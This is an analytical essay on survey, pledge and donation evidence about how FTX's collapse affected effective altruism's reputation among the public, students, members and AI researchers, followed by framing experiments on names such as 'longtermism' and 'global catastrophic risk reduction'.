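FTX could have lowered opinions of effective altruism without causing a visible fall overall. If FTX caused the whole 1.2-point gap, and half the people who know of effective altruism have heard of FTX, the average rating would have fallen by 0.6 points, or about 0.35 standard deviations if ratings vary by 1.7 points. A comparison of 73 people before the collapse with 73 people after it would detect a fall of that size only slightly more than half the time.

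### Students and the doubts they didn't mention

Effective altruism recruits heavily at universities, so students matter more to the movement than most groups. Rethink Priorities commissioned a survey of students on American campuses, conducted between November 2022 and February 2023, that asked what they thought effective altruism meant and where and when they had first heard of it. Of the 233 who had encountered the movement, 13 (5.6%) referred to FTX or Bankman-Fried, directly or indirectly. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 3% to 9%.

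West originally gave the number as 18, then corrected it because five of the students who mentioned FTX had not otherwise encountered effective altruism. The rule that Rethink Priorities later used in the Pulse surveys might have counted those five as aware, which would have made the result 18 out of 238, or 7.6%. Either way, after a few months of intense news coverage, FTX was not the main thing students associated with the movement.

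The Centre for Effective Altruism also polled organisers of university groups in May 2023. On average, they rated their worry about how people on campus saw their group at 3.8 out of 10. Two organisers mentioned FTX, and both said they hadn't seen any effects from it, though one thought this might change in the autumn. Organisers are a biased source, since they mostly meet students who are willing to talk to them and rarely hear from those who have decided that effective altruism is a scam.

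One reader of West's post objected that the questions asked of students would miss most of the damage. Someone might have heard of effective altruism in a philosophy class in 2021, thought less of it after FTX, and still truthfully answer that it means doing the most good and that they heard about it from a professor. The reader suggested asking people whether they had any concerns or negative opinions about effective altruism, and what those were. The reader also expected more people to learn about FTX from Bankman-Fried's trial.

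In the student survey, 13 students connected effective altruism with FTX, and some of the other 220 probably made the connection without mentioning it. We can't tell from the survey how many did. It also has no ratings from before the collapse, so we can't tell whether students came to think less of the movement.

The objection applies less to the surveys of the general public, because those also asked for ratings. A respondent whose opinion has dropped can give a lower score without mentioning FTX or remembering why. The 2025 comparison probably picked up some of this unspoken loss. Its FTX group included everyone who recognised the name, and their average was about a point lower, which is more than one would expect from the handful of outspoken critics in the previous survey. Both Pulse surveys also took place after the trial, and most people who knew of the movement were still positive.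 But samples of 73 people are bad at detecting a moderate, unspoken drop in esteem spread across everyone who knew the movement.

### How many Americans think badly of the movement

Multiplying the share of adults who know effective altruism by the share of those people who dislike it gives an estimate for the whole country. For 2024, using the permissive standard,

1.5% × 22% ≈ 0.33% of adults,

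or somewhat under 900,000 people. The estimate depends on about 16 respondents, so sampling error alone would allow anything from 0.2% to 0.5%. The 2025 figures give a similar range. If 1% to 2% of adults know the movement and 20% to 28% of them dislike it, between 0.2% and 0.6% of adults hold a negative view.

Even if 6.7% of adults know of effective altruism, as the looser coding from 2022 implied, and 28% of them dislike it, that is only about 1.9% of all adults. Not all of these people dislike it because of FTX, since it had critics before 2022.

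This calculation leaves out people who have a bad impression of the movement but couldn't explain what it is. It also gives everyone's opinion equal weight. Half a million critics spread evenly across the country would hardly affect effective altruism, but they could matter a great deal if many were journalists, donors or the students it hopes to recruit. Its critics probably aren't spread evenly, because the people most likely to know the movement are highly educated and well paid.

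### Reactions from people new to the movement

Nearly everyone else has no opinion of effective altruism until a pollster describes it. YouGov gave Americans its one-sentence definition in November 2022, about a week after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and 61% approved while 15% disapproved. Eleven months later, as the trial began, approval was 67%. The increase is a little larger than chance would usually produce in samples of 1,000.

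Over the same period, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of Bankman-Fried rose from 26% to 37%, while the favourable share fell from 16% to 13%. (YouGov's article swaps the two labels for 2023, but it also reports that opinions of him had worsened.) In the published questionnaire from 2022, the question about Bankman-Fried comes before the one about effective altruism, so respondents had probably just been thinking about him. Most of them still approved of the philosophy. This suggests that dislike of him had not turned people against the ideas, but it tells us little about the movement's reputation, because YouGov's definition didn't mention that he belonged to it.

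Rethink Priorities gave respondents who were new to effective altruism a longer description of it. The description called it a philosophy and a community, gave the example of working out how much impact charities have per dollar, and said the movement mostly supports work on global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI. In 2024, 64% of these respondents responded positively and 9% negatively. A little over a quarter were neutral, compared with about one in ten of the people who already knew the movement.

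Among newcomers, 9% responded negatively, compared with 22% or 38% of people who already knew the movement. The researchers thought the contrast notable but warned against attributing it to scandal, because the two groups contain different sorts of people and the newcomers had read only one, fairly flattering, description. A description that began with Bankman-Fried, or with the claim that people should give away a large part of their income, might have drawn a much more negative response.

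In its 2024 survey, Rethink Priorities asked half the respondents whether most Americans could and should give 10% of their income to charities helping people in poor countries. More people disagreed than agreed, and more than three times as many strongly disagreed as strongly agreed. Rethink Priorities notes that the wording was blunter than that of real giving pledges. Still, many people who liked the general idea of effective altruism must have rejected one of its best-known practical suggestions, for reasons unrelated to fraud.

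By early 2025, the share of newcomers who viewed effective altruism positively had fallen from 64% to 57%. Each survey had about 5,000 people, so the drop is far too large to be chance, although Rethink Priorities considers it small in practical terms. Support fell in almost every demographic group, with the largest drops among Republicans, older people and people with less formal education. It fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and from 73% to 67% among Democrats.

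FTX is a doubtful explanation for this fall. These respondents had not heard of effective altruism, so few of them could have known that Bankman-Fried belonged to it, and the description they read didn't include this. FTX was also fading from memory. Bankman-Fried's conviction and sentencing both came before the first survey, so they can't explain a change between the two surveys. The groups whose opinions became less favorable by the most include older people and those with less education, who are among the least likely to know the movement. If the scandal had caused the drop, we would also expect more hostility, but the negative share fell slightly, from 9% to 7%, while the neutral share grew to 36%.

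Politics is a more likely cause. Rethink Priorities ran the 2025 survey between February and April, soon after Donald Trump's inauguration and while his administration was cutting USAID, the government's foreign aid agency. Rethink Priorities' *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?* suggests that this timing might have shifted attitudes to charitable causes. The description named global poverty first among the movement's causes, and some Republicans may have heard it as a defence of foreign aid. That would explain why the gap between the parties widened from 14 points to 17. It explains the six-point drop among Democrats less well, because they had no obvious reason to turn against helping the global poor when a Republican president was cutting the money for it.

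## Members, donors and professional circles after FTX

Members of the effective altruism movement could hardly avoid hearing about FTX's collapse. Afterwards they were less satisfied with the movement, and many had lost trust in its leaders. Over the following year, fewer people pledged, donated or signed up. Most of these figures had at least partly recovered by 2025. There is much less evidence about the opinions of policymakers, journalists and AI researchers, which may matter more.

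### What members said in December 2022

Rethink Priorities had already launched its 2022 survey of effective altruists when FTX collapsed. In December, it worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) to add questions about the crisis, which 1,312 people answered. Respondents rated their current satisfaction with the community from 1 to 10, as well as how satisfied they remembered being at the start of November. The average fell by 0.54 points between the two ratings, and the median fell from 8 to 7.

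The survey team later compared the two satisfaction ratings for the 951 respondents who gave both. Satisfaction fell for 43%, stayed the same for 53% and rose for 4%. Among those whose satisfaction fell, two-thirds dropped by one point and about one in nine by three or more.

The team summarised the change as a probability of superiority, which here means the chance that a member was more satisfied before the collapse than after it, with ties counted as half:

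42.7% + ½ × 53.2% = 69.3%.

The 69.3% figure would have been 50% if as many members' ratings had risen as fallen. The team converted it into an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. Members' ratings typically differ from one another by about 1.7 points, so the half-point drop is only about 0.3 standard deviations relative to that spread. The team's figure is larger because the drop, though small, was very consistent, with about ten members becoming less satisfied for every one who became more satisfied.

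Some readers thought that even a half-point drop was large. People who would rate a community 3 out of 10 mostly leave it, so average ratings in member surveys tend to be between 7 and 9.5, and half a point is a substantial part of that range.

The comparison also relies on memory, and disappointed people may exaggerate how satisfied they used to be. But Rethink Priorities could compare people who took the main survey before the collapse with those who took it after. Satisfaction was lower after the collapse among both the most and the least involved members.

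FTX made members more concerned about the movement's institutions than about its ideas. It raised concerns about the central organisations for 58% of members, about the community and its norms for 55%, and about the organisations' leaders for 48%, but about the principles of effective altruism for only 25%. In a separate question, 31% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders.

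Thirty-eight percent said they were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism publicly. About half of them chose "agree" or "strongly agree", and the rest agreed only somewhat. This may be the most important result for the movement's reputation, because a movement that recruits through friends and colleagues can shrink when its members stop talking about it, even if outsiders have no opinion of it.

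Members who prioritized long-term dangers such as AI were less inclined to distance themselves from the movement, and less concerned on every question, than those who prioritized global poverty or mental health. So the scandal seems to have done least to discourage the members most likely to talk about existential risk, though their satisfaction fell about as much as everyone else's.

Surveys like this can miss the people who matter most, because someone who left effective altruism in disgust in November would probably not fill in a questionnaire in December. Few people were put off by the FTX questions, since about 80% of those invited to answer them did so, compared with 83% who had agreed to answer optional questions before the collapse.

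### The later surveys

*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reports on a smaller survey of 398 members, which ran from December 2023 to early January 2024. Average satisfaction was 6.77, compared with 6.99 among everyone who had answered in the weeks after the collapse. The difference is small, plausibly between 0.05 and 0.41 points, but satisfaction had clearly not recovered.

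Members remembered being less satisfied with the community shortly after the collapse than they were when surveyed. But the researchers could match some of them to their answers from 2022. These people had rated the community 7.4 then but remembered rating it 6.9. This half-point error is as large as the whole drop in the first survey, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons based on memory.

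Moss and colleagues suggest that members may have been remembering a low point that came later than December 2022, when more details had emerged. This is plausible, because early 2023 also brought a sexual misconduct case involving a prominent member, an old offensive email by Nick Bostrom, and arguments about the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a historic building near Oxford, as a conference venue. Because of these events, we can't attribute all of the later dissatisfaction to FTX.

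About three-quarters of respondents gave reasons for being dissatisfied. Of these, 13% cited FTX as a very important reason. More cited the movement's choice of causes (22%), its leadership (20%), or problems with diversity and inclusion (19%). Some complaints about leadership were probably about how leaders had handled FTX, so 13% may understate dissatisfaction over FTX. But many of the other complaints predated the scandal.

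Over the previous year, 39% of members had become less engaged with the movement and 29% more engaged. Only about 6% had permanently stopped promoting effective altruism, 4% had stopped working on its projects, and under 3% had stopped donating. A larger share (31%) had stopped referring to "EA" while continuing to promote its projects or ideas.

Most of the other changes were concentrated among dissatisfied members, but satisfied members had also stopped using the name. In the discussion of the results, Moss suggested that people who still fully supported the movement might have thought it unwise to promote it by name while the press was hostile. If so, the 31% reflects how members expected others to react. Members could easily have been wrong about this, since so few people outside the movement know the name. Moss also pointed out that abandoning a single established name has a drawback,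 because newcomers then find projects with no visible connection between them.

The next full survey of the movement, in 2024, put average satisfaction at 7.11, compared with 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020. The differences are small enough to be chance, but the 2022 figure combines answers from before and after FTX's collapse. The average can also recover without anyone becoming more satisfied, if dissatisfied members leave and more satisfied newcomers replace them. People who joined in 2024 averaged 7.55, while those involved since before 2010 averaged 6.25.

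### Subscriptions, pledges and donations in 2023

A year after the collapse, *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023) compiled the movement's public data on what people had done. Most of the figures changed direction around the time FTX went bankrupt.

The movement's newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 to the start of November 2022. From December 2022 to September 2023, it lost an average of 153 a month. New pledges through Giving What We Can fell by about 70% from the year before. EA Funds, which lets people donate to pools of money that specialists distribute, had drawn more donors every month since its launch than in the same month a year earlier. That streak ended in December 2022, and by September 2023 the number of donors was about 20% lower than a year before.

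In October 2022, the movement's online forum had 143% more logged-in users than a year earlier, but by August 2023 the number was no higher than it had been twelve months before. Google searches related to "effective altruism" also became more negative. In early 2022, only one of the nineteen searches Google listed as most closely related was clearly negative. In the summer of 2023, eight of nineteen were, including "effective altruism cult", and four of those were directly about FTX.

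The pledge figure is the most dramatic and probably the least reliable. AnonymousEAForumAccount had no monthly data after March 2023, so they compared two running totals from the Giving What We Can website and counted 131 new pledges over the next six months. The total for all of 2023 was about 600. Pledges cluster around the New Year, so both numbers could be right, but the fall over the full year may have been well under 70%.

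Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can at the time, agreed that FTX had done more damage than most members recognised. But he thought the analysis overstated the damage, since the comparison year contained unusual spikes, including one from the promotion of William MacAskill's book. Still, Freeman's own daily figures showed a sharp drop in new pledgers and donors in mid-November 2022, when FTX collapsed.

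### Other explanations for the decline

Even the mid-November drop in pledges has a competing explanation. Giving What We Can was then part of a larger charity, Effective Ventures, whose board told it to pause its end-of-year campaigns as part of the legal response to the crisis. Such campaigns matter most in November and December. FTX caused the pause, but the pause would have reduced pledges even if potential donors' opinions of the movement had not changed.

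Money had also become scarcer. FTX's foundation stopped giving, and technology shares and cryptocurrencies had been falling since early 2022, which hurt many of the movement's larger donors. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) at first reported a steady decline in grants since 2022. It withdrew this conclusion after adding more funders, so total funding may not have fallen for long. But one reader calculated from the original data that grants for building up the movement itself, which pay for recruitment, fell by 21% between 2022 and 2024.

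Some decline was likely after the book campaign ended, even without FTX's collapse. Monthly visits to the movement's homepage had jumped from between 10,000 and 20,000 to a peak of about 50,000 in October 2022, before the collapse. Visits to the page that introduces the movement may have been falling since February 2022, with the book only temporarily interrupting the decline.

The measures also overlap as evidence of lost interest. Many people find the newsletter through the introductory page, so fewer visitors to the page mean fewer new subscribers.

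80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice organisation, had a much better year. Its website visits, podcast listening, newsletter sign-ups and applications for advice dipped in the first half of 2023, then recovered by the third quarter. Bella, who worked on its outreach, thought lower interest in effective altruism after FTX was probably one important reason for the dip. But 80,000 Hours had also spent very little on marketing at the end of 2022, and its audience returned when it resumed advertising. It had three full-time outreach staff, which Bella believed was the largest such team in the movement. This suggests that much of the decline elsewhere came from organisations doing less to find people, although 80,000 Hours may also have benefited from a name that doesn't mention effective altruism.

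Bella argued that the movement had merely returned to normal after an exceptional 2022. This explanation fits the forum, which was still about as busy as in early 2022, but not the newsletter or EA Funds, which had begun to shrink after years of growth. Another reader pointed out that public interest in AI had risen sharply in 2023. A movement known for worrying about AI should have gained from this, so even flat figures were disappointing.

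FTX probably caused a good part of the decline, but its collapse led to lost money, paused campaigns and stigma, and the public totals can't show how much each contributed. Separate counts of newsletter cancellations and new subscribers, which the public figures combined, could help. As AnonymousEAForumAccount noted, more cancellations would suggest disillusionment, while fewer new subscribers could reflect less advertising.

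Freeman's account of the donors is the best evidence for stigma. He found that committed donors, both ordinary and well known, had become less willing to recommend pledging to others. They were the people most likely to have heard about FTX and the movement's other troubles. He considered their reluctance a bigger problem than what the general public knew.

### The recovery

CEA reports that the number of people taking part in its programmes grew by 20% to 25% in 2025 at every level of involvement, from first contact to serious commitment, after two years of moderate decline. Its newsletter kept shrinking through 2024 but then grew again, to almost 64,000 subscribers by early 2026.

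| People in each year | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors who viewed at least three pages of the movement's main website | 31,000 | 40,208 | +30% |
| Newsletter subscribers who clicked a link | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| Logged-in users of the online forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| Attendees at EA Global, the main conference series | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| Attendees at EA Summits, which are smaller introductory events | 409 | 1,095 | +168% |

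Much of this growth came where CEA had expanded or improved what it offered. It held nine EA Summits instead of three, promoted its conferences harder and redesigned the website. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports that the share of website visitors who subscribed to the newsletter rose from 0.6% to 2.6%, enough to more than quadruple sign-ups from the site with the same number of visitors. The forum barely grew. The movement could clearly still attract people when it tried, which would have been harder if its name had strongly put off the kind of person it recruits. But the figures don't show that interest had recovered without these efforts.

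New pledges to give 10% of income rose from about 600 in 2023 to 900 in 2024 and 1,100 in 2025. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* puts the 2025 growth at 24%, and growth in temporary "trial" pledges at 43%. It also found that people abandon the 10% pledge faster than Giving What We Can had previously estimated, so counting new pledges alone slightly overstates the recovery. The organisation's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) sets a target of roughly 1,500 new pledges for 2026.

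Donations have recovered unevenly. The Animal Welfare Fund, one of the four pools within EA Funds, raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. CEA had the other three in what it calls maintenance mode while it looked for people to run them, and was doing very little public fundraising. A few rich donors can change these totals, so they don't show whether the number of donors has returned to its level before FTX.

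GiveWell raised $616 million in 2025, 49% more than in 2024, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. Most of the increase came from existing donors, who gave 77% more than the year before. Governments were cutting foreign aid that year, which gave people who care about global poverty an urgent reason to donate. Many of GiveWell's donors may also see themselves as supporting malaria charities rather than effective altruism. The record total shows that the FTX scandal did not stop people from giving large sums to one of the movement's favourite causes, but it is weak evidence of how they view the name "effective altruism".

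Effective altruism's name still makes hiring harder. CEA began 2025 with one full-time employee in marketing and communications, hoped to have seven by the end of the year, and finished with three. It says that damage to the movement's reputation, "real and imagined", made some candidates nervous, though it also blames a small pool of suitable people and the difficulty of building a new team. One applicant said she had previously avoided any job that would put effective altruism on her CV. There may be a real problem in this one profession, but nobody has counted how many qualified people decided not to apply because of the name.

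### Whether AI safety groups should use the name

In 2023 Justen, Base and Li helped organise a meeting of people who build and support the effective altruism movement. Beforehand, the organisers surveyed AI safety experts at companies, research groups and funders. Most respondents agreed that organisations with an effective altruist brand should drop it if they want to contribute to AI safety.

Only 19 of the 54 experts replied, and the organisers had chosen people whom experienced CEA staff already knew. That selection probably favoured the movement, since its critics are less likely to know its staff. If so, the agreement on dropping the brand is more striking, but it doesn't show that FTX was the reason. An organisation may want a neutral name to recruit machine-learning researchers who have no interest in malaria or animal welfare, and respondents also worried about the movement seeming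 like a cult.

Most respondents thought that contact with effective altruism generally improved people's work on AI safety, so they were not rejecting the ideas. Justen and colleagues also asked how people outside the movement who do important AI safety work regard it. The average answer was 4.0. Favourable and unfavourable answers were evenly balanced, and several were neutral. Only 13 people answered, so sampling error alone could move the average by about 0.6 points in either direction. They were also guessing what others thought, so a direct survey of the outsiders would be much better evidence.

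The organisers put similar statements to people invited to the meeting, including many of the movement's leaders, and 41 responded. On a seven-point scale of agreement, they averaged 5.4 for the statement that most outreach on AI safety should avoid presenting effective altruism's ideas or assuming its frameworks. They agreed slightly more strongly (5.7) that the field should include many more people who are not effective altruists. They averaged 4.2, near the middle of the scale, when asked how much they had changed their own work because of FTX.

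The people closest to effective altruism therefore wanted its name to be less closely associated with AI safety. They had good practical reasons, but their opinions don't show how a congressional aide or a machine-learning professor reacts to the name.

### AI researchers

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. A person can hold both views by thinking that a danger deserves research but that its loudest advocates exaggerate it.

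Many of the experts did not know the field's basic ideas. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being shut down. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Unfamiliarity could therefore explain some of the scepticism that effective altruists might attribute to their own reputation. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who think the subject is silly are less likely to read about it.

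The survey has serious limits. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied, and people with strong opinions about AI risk may have been the most willing to reply. Nearly a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship in that field. The results still make it hard to argue that, two years after FTX, the profession as a whole had come to see catastrophic risk as a disreputable topic, though they don't show what it thinks of effective altruism.

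Some researchers object to the movement's involvement. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed thousands of AI researchers about AI's future, including the chance of human extinction. It had received money from EA Funds and other backers of effective altruism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some critics suggested this funding had influenced how the group framed its questions about existential risk. In the same article, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns on AI, said that "EA’s reputation is deteriorating, and backlash is coming."

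Critics in this dispute are using the movement's name to cast doubt on a finding about AI. That is different from disliking the word "extinction", and changing the wording wouldn't answer it. But Scientific American was reporting the opinions of a few people. Some of them were already uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk, so it is unclear whether the funding caused their distrust or whether they would also have rejected the same survey from another funder.

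### Policymakers, technology workers and journalists

Claims about policymakers rest mainly on hearsay and guesswork. In 2023 the interim head of CEA said he had heard that people who work in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX. He found this plausible, but guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles. Both could be right, since a think tank employee might worry that the connection will embarrass her in front of legislators who are unaware of it.

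Politicians had a particular reason to be wary of effective altruism, because Sam Bankman-Fried had spent stolen money on political contributions. An official who took such money, or worked for someone who did, might avoid anything connected with him even if they had no opinion of the movement's philosophy. National polls reach too few legislative staff to show whether this happened.

The same is true of technology workers. One reader of the 2023 results suggested surveying machine-learning researchers, academics in relevant subjects and people in the technology industry around San Francisco, because opinion in these groups might be much worse than among members or the public. CEA's interim head replied that he knew of no plans to do so.

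There is little evidence about journalists, too. According to CEA, one told its chief executive at the start of 2025 that they wanted to write that the movement wasn't dead but had no data to support this. This suggests that the movement's death had become a familiar storyline, though one conversation can't show how common it was. A proper study would code articles about AI safety from a fixed set of newspapers, before and after November 2022, and count how many mention effective altruism or FTX and in what tone. It would also have to account for the huge increase in AI coverage after ChatGPT came out, which could raise the number of hostile articles even if the hostile share were falling.

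New publicity could still change opinion. In early 2026, CEA was preparing for *The Altruists*, a Netflix drama series about FTX, without knowing how it would portray the movement. If the series is popular, it could introduce effective altruism to far more people than have ever been able to describe it, and many of them would first hear of it in a story about fraud.

### The missing test of the messenger

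No published poll or experiment seems to have tested whether people are less willing to accept a warning about AI when they learn it comes from effective altruists. Field's survey had the closest design. He randomly assigned experts to read one of four passages, including one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a vivid account of the near future. But the passages differed in content as well as author, so either could explain a difference in the experts' reactions.

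To measure the messenger's effect, researchers would have to keep the warning identical and vary only the description of its source. One group could read a warning from "AI researchers", a second could read the same warning from "AI researchers funded by effective altruists", and a third could read the second version and also learn that Bankman-Fried had been a prominent supporter of the movement. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of naming effective altruists, and comparing the last two would show the added effect of the link to FTX.

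The third group is essential because so few people know the movement. Someone who has never heard of effective altruists may assume they are generous and competent, and then the name alone could even make the warning more persuasive. A researcher who tested only the name might conclude that the connection is harmless. Political opponents would explain the name, so the third group's message is closer to what voters would hear during a campaign.

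The experiment would be affordable. If 60% of people support a policy when the warning comes from AI researchers, a pollster would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop. Professionals are harder to recruit. With 200 legislative staff in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a drop of about 14 points or more. That would still test the claim that the connection ruins a group's credibility in government.

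The answer would also change the advice to people who warn about AI. They can change the wording if that is what puts audiences off, but if the problem is the source, new wording won't help for long, because an opponent can look up who paid for the message. Removing the movement's name might even make things worse if people resent learning of the connection later. Researchers could also test this by showing another group the warning first and telling them who funded it afterwards.

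## How the public rates the names "longtermism", "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk"

The public likes "longtermism" least of the names that effective altruists use for their ideas, and "global catastrophic risk reduction" is among the names it likes best. The main evidence comes from two experiments that Rethink Priorities published in November 2024 as *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*. Both took place after FTX collapsed, so they can't show whether any of these names used to be more popular. But the pattern of the ratings makes FTX a poor explanation for longtermism's low score.

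### Ratings of names, descriptions and both

In Study 2, the larger experiment, the researchers randomly split about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One group (690 people) rated only names, another (696) rated only descriptions, and the third (710) saw names with descriptions. Everyone used a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". The researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population.

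The nine names were longtermism, effective altruism, effective giving, high impact giving, existential risk reduction, global catastrophic risk reduction, existential security, global priorities research and positive action. Using three groups helps separate reactions to a name from reactions to the idea behind it. If people like a description but rate it lower with its name attached, the name is the problem. A new name won't help much if they dislike the description on its own.

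People in the names-only group had to judge the names without looking anything up. Most names scored much lower in this group than in the other two, mainly because more people chose the neutral midpoint. They probably couldn't tell what a phrase like "global priorities research" meant. Neutral answers can lower an average even when nobody dislikes a name. If half of a group answers 4 (neutral) and half answers 6, the average is 5. If only a fifth stay neutral after reading a description and the rest answer 6, the average rises to 5.6.

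"Positive action" served as a control. The researchers gave it a deliberately vague description, about encouraging people to make the world better in whatever ways make sense to them, and expected few people to object. Its score shows roughly how well a pleasant but empty phrase does, so a name that scores nearly as high probably isn't putting people off. People liked "positive action", "effective giving" and "high impact giving" about as much without a description as with one, perhaps because these names are easier to understand or simply sound nice. The study had no similar benchmark for a low score. One reader suggested adding something everyone would find mediocre, such as "effective lawnmowing", and the researchers agreed that such a comparison would be useful.

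When people saw the names without descriptions, they rated global catastrophic risk reduction only just below the two giving names. They rated existential security relatively poorly and longtermism lower still. Descriptions made people more positive about essentially every name whose meaning had been unclear, except longtermism, which did badly in all three groups. People also chose longtermism least often as their favourite item and most often as their least favourite. The giving names lost their advantage once people read that they meant using evidence to choose charities.

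### "Existential" compared with "global catastrophic"

"Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" were described identically, as a field that seeks to reduce threats that place civilization at risk, such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and dangerous technology. In the group that saw names with descriptions, nobody saw this text twice, and the researchers randomly chose which of the two names appeared with it. Apart from chance, only the name could make the ratings differ. Differences from the ratings of "existential security" could also come from its description, which was longer and added that humanity's risk would stay very low.

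Unfortunately, this cleanest comparison is also a small one. The group had 710 people, so at most about 355 could have seen each name. With that many, the smallest difference the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(2/355) ≈ 0.21 standard deviations,

or around a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. Rethink Priorities did not highlight any difference between the two names when they shared a description. It did single out "global catastrophic risk reduction" as well liked when people saw only names, but existential risk reduction also beat longtermism there.

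Because the names shared a description, this is a fair test of the wording. But not every global catastrophe is existential, so replacing "existential risk" with the more popular "global catastrophic risk" may weaken the claim.

Rethink Priorities had compared similar terms before FTX collapsed. William MacAskill described the results in the summer of 2022, in a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. Alexander had argued that longtermism adds little as a brand for work on existential risk, because the work is worthwhile even if only people alive today count. MacAskill answered that it wasn't obvious whether longtermism or existential risk appealed more to the public. In the tests he had seen, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did best among the terms for danger, a fair amount ahead of "existential risk".

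MacAskill gave no scores or sample sizes. The original report seems never to have been published, and Manifund's page for the later project lists these tests among the team's work for effective altruist organisations, most of which was private. Outsiders can't check how large the gap was. But if MacAskill's account is right, "existential risk" was already the weaker term several months before the scandal.

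He also reported that messages about longtermism and about existential risk did similarly well with educated members of the public. This seems to conflict with Study 2, but the earlier tests showed people whole sentences. One of the three most successful sentences was about ensuring a good future for our children's grandchildren's generation and their parents', and another warned that the reader's children or grandchildren might face a disaster. A reader of MacAskill's reply objected that two of the three were mostly about danger, so their success hardly counted in favour of longtermism. The success of "long-term risk" also suggests that "long-term" isn't what puts people off.

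### Broad ideas compared with specific causes

In Study 3, about 1,200 British adults rated seven items, each with a name and a description. Four were broad ideas (effective altruism, effective giving, global catastrophic risk reduction and longtermism), and three were specific causes (AI safety, pandemic preparedness and climate change action). *Would UK respondents like “effective altruism” or “Global catastrophic risk reduction” more?*, a page on the betting site Manifold, lists all seven. The researchers weighted the sample partly by how people had voted in the 2024 general election.

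AI safety had an average rating of 6.00. The table compares it with three of the broad ideas.

| Item | Average rating | Probability that AI safety gets the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Pandemic preparedness scored about as well as the top two, while effective altruism and climate change action scored close to effective giving. British respondents rated longtermism far below everything else, but were still mildly favourable to it on average (4.75, where 4 is neutral).

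The last column of the table gives the probability of superiority, which Rethink Priorities also used to compare members' satisfaction before and after FTX collapsed. Here it compares randomly drawn ratings of two items, and ties again count as half. Suppose that three people rate effective giving 7, 6 and 4, and that the ratings of longtermism are 6, 5 and 4. There are nine ways to pair a rating from the first set with one from the second. The 7 beats all three ratings of longtermism, for 3 points. The 6 ties once and wins twice, for 2.5 points. The 4 loses twice and ties once, for half a point. The probability of superiority is then

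(3 + 2.5 + 0.5) / 9 = 67%.

Rethink Priorities estimated from respondents' ratings that about 70% of people would choose effective giving over longtermism if they had to pick one. No respondent actually made this choice, and the figure counts half the ties as choices for effective giving, so it doesn't mean that 70% rated effective giving higher. The difference is still large, equivalent to about 0.7 standard deviations if the ratings follow a bell curve. The estimated split between AI safety and global catastrophic risk reduction is close to even.

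The researchers also asked which topic people would most like to learn about. Global catastrophic risk reduction came first, closely followed by AI safety, and longtermism again came last. Pandemic preparedness did relatively poorly despite being well liked, possibly because people felt they had heard enough about pandemics after Covid-19.

The strong result for AI safety is weak evidence about how people react to warnings of extinction, because the description of AI safety mentioned only making advanced AI safe through research and regulation. The description of global catastrophic risk reduction was more alarming, since it mentioned nuclear war and threats to civilization, and people liked it just as much. So people don't seem to dislike an idea merely because it involves enormous disasters.

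### Why FTX is an unlikely cause

Very few people could have connected longtermism with Sam Bankman-Fried, since only 5% of Americans even claimed to know the word when Elsey and Moss asked. Suppose that all of them really knew it and that each gave it a rating four points lower because of FTX, which is an absurdly large effect. The average would fall by

0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points.

British respondents rated the name "longtermism" 0.9 points lower on average than "effective giving". For FTX alone to explain this gap, more than a fifth of respondents would have had to know the word and rate it four points lower because of FTX. Awareness could be higher in Britain than in the United States, but surely not by that much.

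The American group that saw only descriptions never read the word "longtermism", but still liked its description less than the others. This is further evidence against FTX as the reason for longtermism's low ratings. People who had followed the scandal closely might have recognised the idea anyway, but there can't have been many of them.

FTX is also unlikely to explain longtermism's low rating. The scandal should have hurt effective altruism more, since it was Bankman-Fried's own movement. But British respondents rated effective altruism about the same as climate change action, and about the same as effective giving, which has a very similar meaning and no well-known connection to him. This comparison can't rule out a small penalty for effective altruism, since the descriptions differed and there is no rating from before 2022.

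### What people may dislike about longtermism

The description of longtermism mentioned effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", which may have made them seem remote or made people doubt that anyone could do much about them. It was also abstract, while the descriptions of the better-liked items named pandemics, nuclear war or AI. And people who want to prevent a global catastrophe may be thinking mostly of themselves and their families, even if most of the benefits would come later.

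Longtermism also differed from most of the other items because it was described as a moral view, that influencing the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". Liking it meant agreeing to rank the future above some other concerns, whereas most of the other items were movements or fields of work, which people can like without giving anything up. Someone could be glad that researchers work on asteroid impacts and still reject longtermism's claim. The researchers suggested that the name's meaning may be unclear, or that people distrust anything ending in "-ism" because it sounds like an ideology.

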